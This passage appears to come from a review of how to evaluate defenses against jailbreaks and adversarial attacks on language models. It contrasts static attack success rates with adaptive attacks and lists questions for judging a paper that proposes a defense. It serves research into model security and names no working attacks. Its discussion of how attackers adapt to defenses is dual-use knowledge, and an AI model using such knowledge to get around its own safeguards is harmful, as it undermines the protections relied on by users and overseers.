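Rando and colleagues mention the opposing view that preventing jailbreaks might be simpler in one respect, since the developer wants to rule out a behavior in every context, while an image classifier must be able to give every label in the right context. Another opposing view is that protection that works most of the time might be good enough in practice. They suggest that each paper state whether it studies a real security problem or a scientific question. A realistic attacker suits security work, and a precise, limited problem such as small pixel changes suits a scientific question.

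### Claims that need more than a static score

A static score can support the claim that a defense stops a particular list of known attacks while allowing a measured share of legitimate work. Such a score is useful for rejecting a defense that fails, or for checking that an update hasn't reopened an old weakness. Claiming that a defense will stop new attacks requires an adaptive test, and claiming that it is better than another defense requires testing both with the same cases, number of tries and judging method.

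Conley and Chang cite a meta-analysis by Ren and colleagues, which found that scores for static adversarial robustness closely track models' general capabilities, while scores from tests in which the attack changes do so much less closely. A rise in static scores over time may therefore come from more capable models rather than from progress on security.

The claim that a technology favors defenders is broader still. It depends on the resources needed to find and copy each new attack, how quickly the defender can notice and repair a weakness, how much damage one successful attack does, and whether attackers or defenders gain more as their tools improve. A static attack success rate (ASR) measures none of these. An adaptive ASR covers only part of the question unless the testers repeat the attack after the defender has responded and record the resources both sides used.

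A reader can put these questions to a paper that proposes a defense:

1. What may the attacker know, change and query, and is the claim limited to that attacker?
2. Did anyone design an attack after the defense was final, and does the same attack work on a similar system with a known weakness?
3. How many tries did the attacker get on each case, and was the success rate still rising when the test stopped?
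4. Who or what decided whether an attack had succeeded, and how often did people agree?
5. How did the undefended model do on exactly the same cases?
6. How much legitimate work did the defense block at the setting used for the security test?
7. Who chose the test cases, and did they choose any because earlier attacks had succeeded or failed on them?
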